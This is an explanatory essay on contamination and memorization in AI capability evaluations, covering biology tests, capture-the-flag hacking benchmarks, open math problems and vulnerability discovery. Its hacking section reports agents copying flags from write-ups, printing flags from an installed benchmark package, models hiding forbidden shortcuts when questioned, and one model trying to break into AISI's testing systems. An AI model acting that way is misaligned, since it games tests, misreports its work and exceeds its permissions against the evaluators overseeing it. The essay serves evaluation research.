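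Cao and colleagues tested three explanations. The first was that the models prefer certain positions, such as the first option, but shuffling the options made almost no difference. The second was that the models prefer answers that are common in general. To test this, the researchers kept each correct answer and replaced the three wrong ones with wrong answers from other questions. The MMLU score of Qwen2-72B, a large Chinese model, fell from 48.8% to 35.3%, which is still above chance, so a preference for common answers explains only part of the effect.

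The third explanation is contamination, in which a model that trained on the test may recognize a set of four options and recall which was correct. The researchers trained a small model on 15 MMLU subjects and tested it on those and 15 others. When the model saw only the answer options, its accuracy rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on the subjects it had trained on and from 27.7% to 36.5% on the others. They conclude that contamination is the main cause of guessing from the options.

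The experiment shows that contamination can produce the effect, but not that it did so in the released models. Scores could also have dropped after the wrong options were replaced because options written for the same question often reveal what it was about, while options borrowed from other questions do not. WMDP is also a counterexample, because the best of the three models at guessing its answers was Llama 3.3, whose training data reportedly ends in December 2023, before the test came out. A high score from the options alone is a reason to distrust a test, but it does not show whether the model used leaked answers, a trick or knowledge of the subject.

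For the same reason, Cao and colleagues' method for detecting contaminated questions could mislead an evaluator of biological risk. It shuffles the options four times and flags a question if the model picks the right answer at least twice without seeing the question. A model that knew the biology would often do this, so an evaluator might mistake its knowledge for contamination. Independent random guesses would also trigger the flag 26% of the time.

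### Tests that a stored answer cannot solve

The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety made the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to cover practical laboratory knowledge that is hard to look up. Its multiple-choice questions include images. Experts average 22.1%, which would be below chance on a test like WMDP, so percentages on the two tests are not comparable.

Recent models score far above the experts. According to Anthropic's April 2026 system card, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% and Claude Mythos Preview 57.4%. Claude Mythos 5.1, a successor from later in 2026, scored 58% according to its system card. Small differences between models mean little on this test. When Anthropic updated its version, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order.

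The VCT is better evidence of practical knowledge than WMDP, but models still answer it by choosing among options. Anthropic does not report how well they do when shown the options without the questions, which would be a simple way to rule out the guessing that affected a third of WMDP. The company treats any score above the experts' average as notable. All its recent leading models score more than twice that average, so the VCT no longer helps decide which of them need stronger safeguards.

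Tests on unpublished data rule out memorized answers more firmly. Anthropic uses two such tests from Dyno Therapeutics, a company that designs gene therapies with AI. In the first, the model receives RNA sequences, each with a score from a laboratory measurement, but is not told what was measured. It must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score as high as possible. Since 2018, Dyno has given the same task to 57 people, mostly leading job candidates in machine learning for biology. They had two to three hours to complete it.

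Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 each averaged above the 75th percentile of these people in design and above the 90th in prediction. In one of its eight attempts, Mythos 5.1 predicted scores better than the best person. None of the models could have looked up the answers, so they must have found patterns in the data. However, the task is mainly data analysis, and Anthropic describes success on it as necessary but not sufficient for serious design of new biological sequences.

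The second test uses a harmless virus that carries gene therapies into cells. The model has to predict which of 1,000 unpublished variants of the virus's outer shell will assemble correctly. In some versions of the test, it also receives public data on a different strain, which can mislead because patterns that hold for one strain may not hold for another. Several earlier Claude models did worse with the extra data than without it, which is what we would expect if they had picked up a shallow heuristic. Anthropic reports in the June 2026 card that Mythos 5 did about equally well in all versions, and takes this as a sign of better scientific judgment. Because the evaluator supplies the misleading patterns, they can measure the effect directly, rather than having to guess which ones a model might have learned, as in most tests.

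### Trials with and without a model

A controlled trial measures what people can do with a model that they could not do without it. To test Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons or defense to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure that is already in the scientific literature. They had 16 working hours. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a model. Graders checked each protocol at 18 critical points, where a mistake would make the procedure fail.

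| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than the six who had only the internet. The control group could also look things up, so any improvement came from help beyond what a search engine provides. This makes it less important whether the model recalled the steps or worked them out.

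Even so, none of the protocols would have worked as written, because the best ones still had two critical failures. The average number of failures can fall a lot while a working protocol remains very unlikely. If each of the 18 points failed independently and with equal probability, an average of 6.6 failures would mean a 0.03% chance of a protocol with no failures, and an average of 4.3 would mean a 0.7% chance. Anthropic had set the bar for a notable result at fewer than 1.8 failures, and at exactly 1.8 the chance would be 15%.

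The trial could overstate or understate how much the model helps. It ended with a written document, and even a perfect protocol can fail in the laboratory. The groups were also small. Anthropic's first threshold concerns people with much less training than the participants had, and such novices might gain more because they have more to learn. Experts who tested Mythos Preview reported that it helped most in the areas they knew least about, but one warned that people may miss its errors there. Anthropic's later tests of Mythos 5.1 support this warning, because users who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes more often, while others carried them forward. Novices' own ratings of how much a model helped them are therefore weak evidence.

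For Mythos 5, Anthropic instead compared teams that all had the model but differed in expertise. Each of the six teams paired a biologist with a specialist in using language models, and had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists did better than all three teams with plant-disease experts. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

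With six teams, this result could easily be luck. If expertise made no difference, general biologists would take the top two places one time in five, and they could still do so if experts had a moderate advantage. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams and Mythos 5.1, the expert teams did slightly better, though graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others. The exercise suggests that the model makes up for much of the missing expertise on this task. It does not measure how much the model adds, because every team used it.

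### What Anthropic concluded

Anthropic says it is hard to be sure that any of these models has crossed the first threshold, but it has treated them all as if they had. It therefore uses safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous requests. Its later *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* is more definite, stating that Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, could give a malicious actor significant help that is not available elsewhere.

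Anthropic decided that none of the models had crossed the second threshold, although it judged Mythos 5 to be close. Its main reasons came from people who had worked with the models rather than from test scores. Reviewers found that Mythos 5 reliably recombined and extended published knowledge but rarely proposed anything new. It also carried out plans after noticing flaws in them, and gave invented numbers as confidently as ones it had found. Mythos 5.1 had similar weaknesses. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether the models' biological designs would work, so the decision rests on experts' judgment of written plans.

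Automated scores carried less weight, partly because grading details can change them. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one long virology task, below Mythos Preview's 0.81. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps that earn points, not to reduced capability. Refusals can also look like ignorance, so the company ran many tests on versions of the models without their usual safeguards.

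### When the stored fact is the hazard

A model that has "memorized the answer" on these tests may have stored only which option is correct in a particular set of four, or it may have stored the fact itself. In the first case, its score is inflated, but it can't give the fact to a user who words the question differently. In the second case, if the fact is one of the harmless ones that WMDP uses as stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, a leak of the test makes the score a poor guide to what else the model knows. If the fact is dangerous, the model can pass it on to users, and tracing it to the training data doesn't reduce that risk.

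Evidence of memorization therefore matters differently for the two thresholds. For new weapons, it is a good reason to discount a score, because a model that can only repeat published work lacks the ability being tested. For known weapons, repeating published work may be most of what an attacker needs. Reviewers praised the Mythos models most for finding and combining results from the literature, which is the kind of help that the known-weapons threshold covers. To judge that risk, an evaluator needs to know whether the model gives the information in response to a freely worded request, how often it is wrong, and how much it adds to what the same person could find with a search engine.

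## Hacking challenges: solved, copied or recalled

Evaluators of hacking ability can let an agent attack an isolated computer system and see whether it succeeds, whereas evaluators of biological risk usually have to judge written answers because they can't let a model carry out a dangerous experiment. Hacking evaluations usually use *capture-the-flag challenges*, in which the designer builds a program or system with a deliberate weakness and hides a secret string, the *flag*, where only someone who exploits the weakness should find it. A player may have to undo weak encryption, work out what a program does without its source code, or get past a website's protections. An agent receives a description of the challenge, some files or a network address, and tools such as a command line. It submits the flag when it finds it.

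Scoring needs no expert, because a program can compare the submitted flag with the correct one, and blind guessing hardly ever works. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, checked records of agents working on Cybench, a public collection of 40 competition challenges. Every model had tried to guess at least one flag, and no guess was right. But flags are easy to look up. A reused challenge normally keeps the same flag, and after a competition, players and organizers often post *write-ups* that explain the solution and sometimes include the flag.

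Developers use these challenges to decide whether to release models. Meta gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model ten attempts at each of the 40 Cybench challenges, according to its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). The model solved 10, while three already openly available models solved 7, 10 and 11. It also solved one of 12 private challenges, and the others solved one or two. Meta rated the cyber risk as moderate and released the model's weights. Because Meta compared models with one another, contamination that raised all the scores equally would not have changed its conclusion.

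Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, score 100% on the 35 Cybench challenges that Anthropic runs, according to *Cybench*, a summary of Anthropic's results. An agent could get that score by being highly skilled or by remembering every write-up.

### Challenges without a published solution

An agent can't have memorized a challenge that hasn't been released yet. For *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) therefore entered agents in five online competitions in July and August 2025. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with two agent programs that supply the model with tools and instructions. All six combinations shared one team account to avoid crowding the scoreboard. A program between the agents and the competition forwarded only the first correct flag for each challenge and hid each agent's progress from the others, so that every agent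 started from scratch.

With up to three attempts per challenge, the agents solved 6.3% of the live challenges on average. They solved 14.4% of 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, a public collection from competitions held between 2017 and 2023. If the two sets were equally hard, the models would have stored solutions to about 9% of the public challenges, according to the formula for altered questions in an earlier section. More than half of their successes on the public challenges would then depend on memory.

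The live and public sets were probably not equally hard. Lee and colleagues compared them using weights from CTFtime, a website that tracks competitions. The live competitions had an average weight of 39.6 and the public ones 31.6, so harder challenges may explain part of the gap. The weights are a rough guide, because each applies to a whole competition and depends partly on who took part and how the community voted. A closer comparison would match live and public challenges that similar shares of human teams had solved. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate difficulty from contamination.

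Their success rates are also out of date. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models on 95 flag challenges, and on the hardest GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Newer models can still do much worse on fresh material. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's published figures, reports that GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 100% to 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Again, the score may have fallen because the replacements are new, because they are harder, or both.

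Testing a model on new challenges also doesn't rule out shallow heuristics, because many new challenges resemble old ones. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten realistic challenges and gave credit for partial progress. The agents did best on common types of challenge and worst on those that required an unusual discovery or a long series of adjustments. They may have relied on familiar patterns, though people also find unusual challenges harder.

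### Flags from the web and flags from memory

Lee and colleagues also added web search to one of the agent programs and ran it on the public benchmark, where its success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. In the logs, they found 63 cases in which the agent copied a flag from an outside source and 8 in which it used a write-up. In one case, the agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contains every flag, and printed the one it needed.

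The two success rates correspond to 68 and 130 solved challenges out of 540 (180 for each of three models). The agent therefore solved 62 more challenges, fewer than the 71 cases of copying, so copying could account for the whole improvement. However, the agent might have solved some of those challenges without copying.

On one challenge, the agent read general tutorials and then found the weakness in the program itself, much as a human player might, rather than using search as a shortcut. However, the instructions required every plan to begin with a web search and suggested looking for "techniques and solutions", so the experiment does not show how often agents copy without such encouragement. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) reports that at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench attempts succeeded through online answers or walkthroughs. CAISI had neither told those agents to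 search for solutions nor forbidden them to do so.

In all 71 cases, the agents found the material online during the test. A later review, *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), mistakes this copying for memorization and says the agents retrieved the flags from training data. It also says that success fell by 29% once those cases were excluded, but that figure comes from a separate experiment without the search tool.

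Copied and recalled answers need different remedies. Blocking the internet stops an agent from downloading a flag, but not from recalling one it has memorized. Testing the agent on challenges released after its training ended doesn't stop it from downloading the solutions. CAISI now limits agents' internet access in cyber tests to installing software packages and visiting approved websites, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*.

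In the separate experiment, Lee and colleagues tried to measure the role of memory by telling GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to use "any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment" and to rely only on their own reasoning. Successes fell 29%, from 49 to 35 out of 360 (13.6% to 9.7%). The researchers infer that contamination probably accounted for a significant part of the original success.

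This is a weak test of memory for several reasons:

- Nobody knows whether a model can ignore what it has memorized, so it may have kept using stored solutions.
- Everything a model knows about computer security is pre-trained knowledge. A model that took the instruction literally might have avoided legitimate methods or given up sooner.
- The researchers also meant the instruction to discourage searches for existing solutions, so a real effect would not have to come from memory.
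- The drop of 3.9 points has a standard error of about 2.4 points if the results are independent, so it could be due to chance.

The researchers could have checked for the second problem by giving the same instruction in the live competitions, where there were no stored solutions to suppress. If the success rate had fallen there too, the instruction would have been interfering with ordinary problem-solving.

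### The same weakness in different code

A second approach keeps a public challenge but changes its appearance. For *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) built Evolve-CTF, a tool that rewrites a challenge's Python code without changing what it does, so the same strategy still exploits the same weakness. They chose 16 challenges, 2 from Cybench and 14 from an easier collection called InterCode-CTF, and produced 24 versions of each, including the original.

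Some versions have new names for variables and functions. Others contain misleading comments, loops and conditions that never take effect, or functions that the program never uses. One kind combines all four additions, with less of each to limit the code's length. The most drastic change came from a separate *obfuscation* program, which makes code hard to read by renaming everything, encrypting text and compressing the result.

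They tested nine models from late 2025 or earlier, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Four of the models also ran with extra reasoning, making 13 configurations in all. Each configuration attempted every version five times, giving these average success rates.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| New names | 97.3% |
| Added comments | 97.0% |
| Added conditions | 95.1% |
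| Added functions | 94.3% |
| Added loops | 88.5% |
| All four additions | 64.0% |
| New names and all four additions | 55.7% |
| Obfuscation | 28.4% |

Changing the names had almost no effect, unlike in the disguised SWE-bench projects, so the agents evidently didn't need familiar names to solve these challenges. But as with the altered school problems, a small drop can't show how many solutions they had memorized, because the researchers had chosen challenges that strong models could reliably solve.

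The results on the obfuscated versions are some evidence that the agents weren't reciting memorized flags. The rewritten programs behave like the originals, so a memorized flag should still have been correct. Three of the 16 challenges only require the agent to run a file, and the agents nearly always solved these in every version. Their average of 28.4% across all 16 obfuscated challenges therefore implies that they solved only about 12% of the other 13. They should have done better if they could often recognize a challenge from its description and recite the flag.

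The large drops don't show that the agents lacked a general procedure for solving these challenges. In 97.9% of failures, the agent reached its limit of 200,000 tokens, while in only 1.1% it used up its three submissions on wrong flags. On versions with all four additions, the agents ran almost twice as many commands as on the originals, often to search for the important lines. In one failed attempt on an obfuscated challenge, DeepSeek V3.2 quickly recognized that the code was compressed, but its decompression script contained a syntax error. By the time it had a working script, it had too few tokens left to finish. It might have succeeded with a higher limit, so an evaluator who reported only the failure could give false reassurance.

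### What happened before the flag appeared

A third approach keeps the challenges unchanged and examines how each agent got its flag. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) developed CTF-ABACUS to do this and applied it to the execution traces of 1,435 attempts at 240 public challenges from four benchmarks. The attempts came from six models, three American (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) and three Chinese (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.7 Max).

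The method lists an agent's actions in order, each with the response it received. Fixed rules can find where the flag first appears in this trace. A language model has to identify the first action that really exploits the target, because the same command can be a legitimate step in one challenge and reveal an exposed flag in another. The method then determines the flag's origin from where it first appeared and whether that was before or after the exploit.

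| Where the flag first appeared | Classification | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| In the target, after an exploit | Demonstrated exploit | 770 |
| In the target, without an earlier exploit | Exposed flag | 151 |
| In an outside source, such as a website | Looked up | 8 |
| Only in the agent's reasoning | Decided by people | 127 |

Human reviewers concluded that the agents had derived 115 of the 127 flags in the last row and recalled 9. An agent might derive a flag by decoding a message in its written reasoning, without running any code. Of the other three flags, one had leaked from material supplied during the run, one was a lucky guess, and one had an unclear origin.

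In one case of recall, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program file it needed. It described the challenge as "well-known" and produced the flag without running anything. In a case of copying, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the website it was supposed to attack, so it found the organizers' write-up online and read the flag there. In both cases, a network failure had prevented the agent from solving the challenge as intended. Such failures can make recall and copying look more common than they would be in a working test.

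Demonstrated exploits account for 73% of all recovered flags, and for 62% to 87% depending on the benchmark. When Milner and colleagues counted only these, the six models' scores fell by 17.4 to 22.6. They print these figures as percentages, but their totals fit percentage points, since the overall share of successful attempts fell from about 75% to about 55%, a relative drop of 27%. The models' ranking also changed.

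This standard is strict because it gives no credit for the 115 derived flags. On one challenge, all six models derived the flag without running the intended attack. If derived flags count as solutions, the overall drop is about 12 points. Most of that drop comes from exposed flags, which agents could read without exploiting the weakness. Exposed flags cause false alarms, but they result from faults in the test and have little to do with memory.

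### Checking the judges

Automated judges are necessary because traces can be very long. In the 6,390 attempts at flag challenges studied in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, many transcripts exceeded 10,000 words. Simpler methods don't work well. Milner and colleagues tried to detect unsupported flags from keywords in the command that produced them, but their detector marked 29.0% of unsupported flags and 28.2% of properly supported ones.

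They checked their judges in three ways. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol labeled every trace separately, to expose either judge's bias toward agents from its own model family. An audit of how well the labels fit the traces gave an average score of 98.3 out of 100. Finally, security researchers re-judged 92 cases without seeing the verdicts, and agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an exploit was demonstrated and 86.7% of the verdicts that none was.

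The human check is the most informative, because models also carried out the audit and might make the same mistakes as the judges. If the security researchers were right whenever they disagreed with the judges, and the same error rates applied to all the flags, about 50 of the 770 demonstrated exploits would no longer count as demonstrated, and about 20 of the 151 exposed flags would now count. The share of flags with a demonstrated exploit would fall from 73% to 70%. These error rates are uncertain because they come from only 92 cases.

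The judges also had no official solutions to compare the traces with. CAISI found that its own model reviewers often mistook legitimate solutions for unintended ones, and were much more reliable when given the write-ups. Milner and colleagues admit that on trivial or faulty challenges even a human reviewer can't always tell an exploit from a shortcut.

Reading an agent's trace is a more reliable way to detect cheating than asking the agent. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes tried forbidden shortcuts in hacking tests. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When AISI asked the models afterward, their answers did not reliably disclose the shortcuts, and their written reasoning often did not mention them. AISI combines an automated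 monitor with manual review, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has affected its published results.

A shortcut can also be evidence of a dangerous ability, so an evaluator who discards the attempt as cheating could miss an important warning. On one challenge that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to break into the institute's testing systems. It set off a security alert but did not get in. If it had, the flag would not have shown that the model could solve the intended challenge, but the break-in would have demonstrated real hacking skill.

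### When an agent carries out a remembered solution

The main weakness of trace evidence is that an agent can remember a published solution and carry it out. The write-up that Claude Opus 4.8 found online lists the steps for getting the flag. If the target had been working, a model that had memorized those steps could have followed them, obtained the flag from the target and submitted it. An agent that had discovered the vulnerability by itself could have taken the same steps, and CTF-ABACUS would classify both as demonstrated exploits.

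The nine recalled flags are only those that an agent recited, so they don't measure how much the agents relied on memory. Any number of the 770 demonstrated exploits could have followed a remembered write-up. Evaluators of software agents face the same problem when a model remembers a bug fix but writes and tests it like a new one.

An agent's trace sometimes contains hints about how it solved a challenge. An agent that follows several false leads before it finds the weakness probably isn't following a write-up, while one that goes straight to the weakness might be. In CTF-ABACUS, the judge labeled at least one step as analysis of the weakness in only 46.1% of the runs with a demonstrated exploit. Memory could explain the lack of such steps in the rest, but some challenges need little analysis, and agents may have done it in their reasoning, which the list of steps leaves out.

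Rewriting the code does not solve this problem either, because Evolve-CTF deliberately preserves the working strategy. An agent that remembers the plan has to find where to apply it in unfamiliar code, but it doesn't have to devise the plan. Only fresh challenges solve the problem, because they have no published solution to remember.

| Other explanation for a correct flag | Live challenge | Rewritten challenge | Execution trace |
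|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the flag from the web | largely rules it out | does not rule it out | can reveal it |
| Recited a memorized flag | rules it out | does not rule it out | can reveal it |
| Found the flag exposed | does not rule it out | does not rule it out | can reveal it |
| Recognized familiar code | makes it less likely | makes it less likely | does not reveal it |
| Carried out a remembered solution | rules it out | does not rule it out | does not reveal it |

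How much a remembered solution matters depends on the threat. Many real attacks use publicly known weaknesses that the victim hasn't fixed. An agent that can recall a published method and carry it out against a working system is dangerous in those cases, and a trace of it doing so is good evidence that it can. The same trace is much weaker evidence that the agent could break into a system whose weaknesses nobody has described.

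To test that ability, an evaluator could enter agents in live competitions and check their traces for exposed or copied flags. Precise results would be hard to get. The competitions that Lee and colleagues entered lasted only about two days, so they couldn't repeat the runs often enough to calculate reliable margins of error.

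## New results: open mathematical problems and unknown software flaws

Even a brand-new hacking challenge has a solution that its designer knows, but nobody knows the solution to an open mathematical problem. A model that solves an open problem therefore cannot have looked up the answer. This holds only if the problem really is open, and an episode in October 2025 showed how easily people can be wrong about that.

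The problems came from a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects questions posed by Paul Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician. On October 12, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI praised GPT-5 Pro's skill at literature search, writing that it had "solved" problem 339 by realizing that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. His colleague Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, restated this as a claim that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", The Decoder reports.

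Bloom objected that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, and Weil deleted the post. The search was useful, but people had mistaken its results for new solutions.

Outdated labels were already common on the site. Over 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, 111 problems went from "open" to "solved". Some of the solutions were years old, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). In the months after the episode, AI tools helped move about 100 more problems to "solved", mostly by finding earlier papers, though in many cases a model combined existing theorems into a solution.

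It is hard to confirm that a result is new, because evaluators must show that no one has published it before. An old paper may state the result in different terms or prove it as a step toward something else. Evaluators can reduce the risk of overlooking an earlier solution by choosing problems that many specialists follow, since those specialists would soon notice a published solution. They can also have a second model search for an earlier solution before they credit the first model with a new one.

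### Results with no earlier answer to find

The main results of 2026 pass this check much more easily. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points has 180 such pairs, and other arrangements have more. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. OpenAI (2026) quotes a 2005 book that calls the question possibly the best known in its field, so an overlooked solution is very unlikely. A model that only repeated the literature would also have been more likely to support the conjecture. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), called the disproof the first autonomously produced AI result that was exciting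 in itself.

The second case is the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns polynomial maps. These turn several numbers into several others using only addition and multiplication. For example, one such map takes (x, y) to (x + y², y), and subtracting y² from the first number undoes it. A map can be undone near any point where a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is not zero. The conjecture held that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, as in the example, then another polynomial map undoes the whole map.

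In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-variable counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that came out of work with Claude Fable 5. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed it with a proof-checking program in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao notes that it is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Even a program that tried only maps made of three polynomials of degree four or less, with every coefficient equal to −1, 0 or 1, would have 3<sup>105</sup>, or about 10<sup>50</sup>, maps to try, because each polynomial has 35 coefficients. The model, or the people directing it, must have had some way of narrowing the search.

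*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), a blog post from the same week, describes an exchange in which its author asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample appeared. Claude replied that no counterexample existed. We would expect this reply if the counterexample was missing from the training data, but it is weak evidence of that, because the post does not name the version of Claude and models also fail to recall material that was in their training data.

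These were two of many results. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months. The previous record for a full year was four. AI systems, or people working with them, resolved 88 of the 95 problems in the top 300 that were resolved in 2026, according to a passage quoted in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026). The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved in November with internal Claude models. A few of these problems might turn out to have forgotten solutions, as the Erdős problems did, but that cannot explain such a large jump among the problems mathematicians discuss most.

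Trying huge numbers of candidates until one works suits counterexamples, where a single success settles the question, better than proofs about infinitely many cases. The models' successes are not confined to counterexamples. djbinder found that counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results in the top 300, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 78 (21%) of the 372 problems on which OpenAI published results on October 6 were counterexamples. This evidence does not rule out that the models mainly search, because a model can also find a proof by trying many candidates.

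### New answers from known methods

If an answer is new, the model can't have looked it up, but it may have used a published method, a heuristic or something it worked out for itself. The no-carry machine, for example, gets 312 + 425 right without having the answer stored, because its rule works for sums that need no carrying.

In the unit distance case, the mathematical tools were known and only their use on this problem appears to be new, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Bubeck told the magazine that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Another mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, thought AI systems have an advantage because they can try all the known methods and keep going "for longer and in more treacherous waters" than people can.

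In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses to OpenAI's October release, Roman Sauer identifies the exact source of a method used in the solutions to two problems. The method is a favorite trick that replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended it in another paper. OpenAI's solutions relied on the trick and on both papers, although Sauer considered the two problems as far apart as problems could be. He still called the solutions deeply creative, and remarked that mathematicians too get by with a few tricks used repeatedly.

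This resembles what Ruis and colleagues found for much simpler questions, where the influential training documents tended to contain a method rather than the answer. It also shows how hard it is to test whether a model has stored a method, because a search for duplicates looks for matching text and the same method can be written in many ways. Sauer recognized this method as Sauer's own, but a method could easily pass as new if its inventor never reads the proof.

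Elliptic curves show how far a model can get with an old technique. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, which has the solution x = 3, y = 5. From one solution in whole numbers or fractions, mathematicians can construct others by drawing lines through known points. The *rank* of a curve is, roughly, the number of independent solutions they need to construct all the rest. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, so specialists look for curves with higher and higher ranks.

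In 2006 Noam Elkies raised the record for the rank of an elliptic curve from 24 to 28 by taking suitable slices of a more complicated surface, as Quanta Magazine recounts. The next improvement, to 29, took until 2024. The research organization Epoch AI therefore made finding a curve of rank 30 a test problem for AI. Epoch AI writes in *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* that it hopes an AI would solve the problem through a useful new idea.

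In August 2026, Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell used an internal version of Claude and presented curves with ranks of at least 30 and at least 31, three days apart. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* reports that both know the field well and that they used a relatively simple prompt. These AI-assisted searches used the technique that Elkies had pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026). The record has since reached 32, but AI's role in it is less clear, because *Rank ≥ 32* (2026), a page that lists the curve and its 32 points, credits Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li and does not mention AI.

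Experts had advanced by one step in 18 years, so it was plausible for Epoch AI to think that the next step needed a new idea. Slow human progress can also mean that an existing method needs more patience or computation than anyone had applied. The technique for finding the curves of rank 30 and 31 was almost certainly in the training data, although the curves themselves certainly were not.

Other results look less like extensions of known work. One of OpenAI's October proofs shows that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues explain that the problem had stayed open because the obvious route required a certain way of defining the whole numbers within the fractions, and nobody could find one. The model's proof avoids that route. Another proof, a partial step toward the Riemann hypothesis that preceded the full proof,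 introduces a new tool, but its text describes the contribution as making two existing methods compatible. So some of the models' proofs take routes that specialists had not found, although the parts may still come from the literature.

It is harder to tell what kind of capability produced the Jacobian counterexample. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen note that it came without an explanation. They show that a few simple properties account for which combinations of variables appear in its formulas, but they cannot explain the coefficients. So although anyone can check the counterexample in minutes, we can learn very little from it about how the model found it.

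### Flaws that nobody had reported

Finding unknown software flaws provides the same kind of evidence about a dangerous ability. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic argued that memorization cannot explain such discoveries, because a flaw nobody has reported cannot have been in the training data.

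Confirming such a discovery means showing that the flaw is real and that it is new. The first is often straightforward, because a crash on a particular input is objective evidence. Human reviewers also checked Anthropic's reports before the company sent them to the software's developers. The main evidence that a flaw is new is that it was still there, since developers normally fix serious flaws once they hear of them. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because someone might have filed a report years ago that the developers overlooked, or fixed the same mistake in a related program. Either would be like a forgotten paper on an Erdős problem.

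Outsiders could check only a small part of the claim at first. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so Anthropic withheld their details. For some of them, it published cryptographic fingerprints of its reports. These will let it prove later that it had written the reports by the time it published the fingerprints, but they don't show that the flaws are real or new.

The best-known criticism came from AISLE, a company that builds its own AI system for finding flaws. It isolated the relevant code from examples that Anthropic had made public and showed it to smaller, cheaper models. All eight models, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, recognized a prominent flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. AISLE concluded that the advantage comes more from the system built around the model than from the model itself.

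Recognizing a flaw in a selected piece of code is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which is flawed, and a model flags the flawed function 90% of the time and each sound one 5% of the time. The model looks excellent if it is shown only the flawed function, but it would raise about 500 false alarms if it were run on the whole program. A fair comparison would give the small models the entire program, or at least include sound code that looks similar. However, a team that can check alarms reliably and automatically could work through all 500, so AISLE may be right that a good system can make up for a weaker model.

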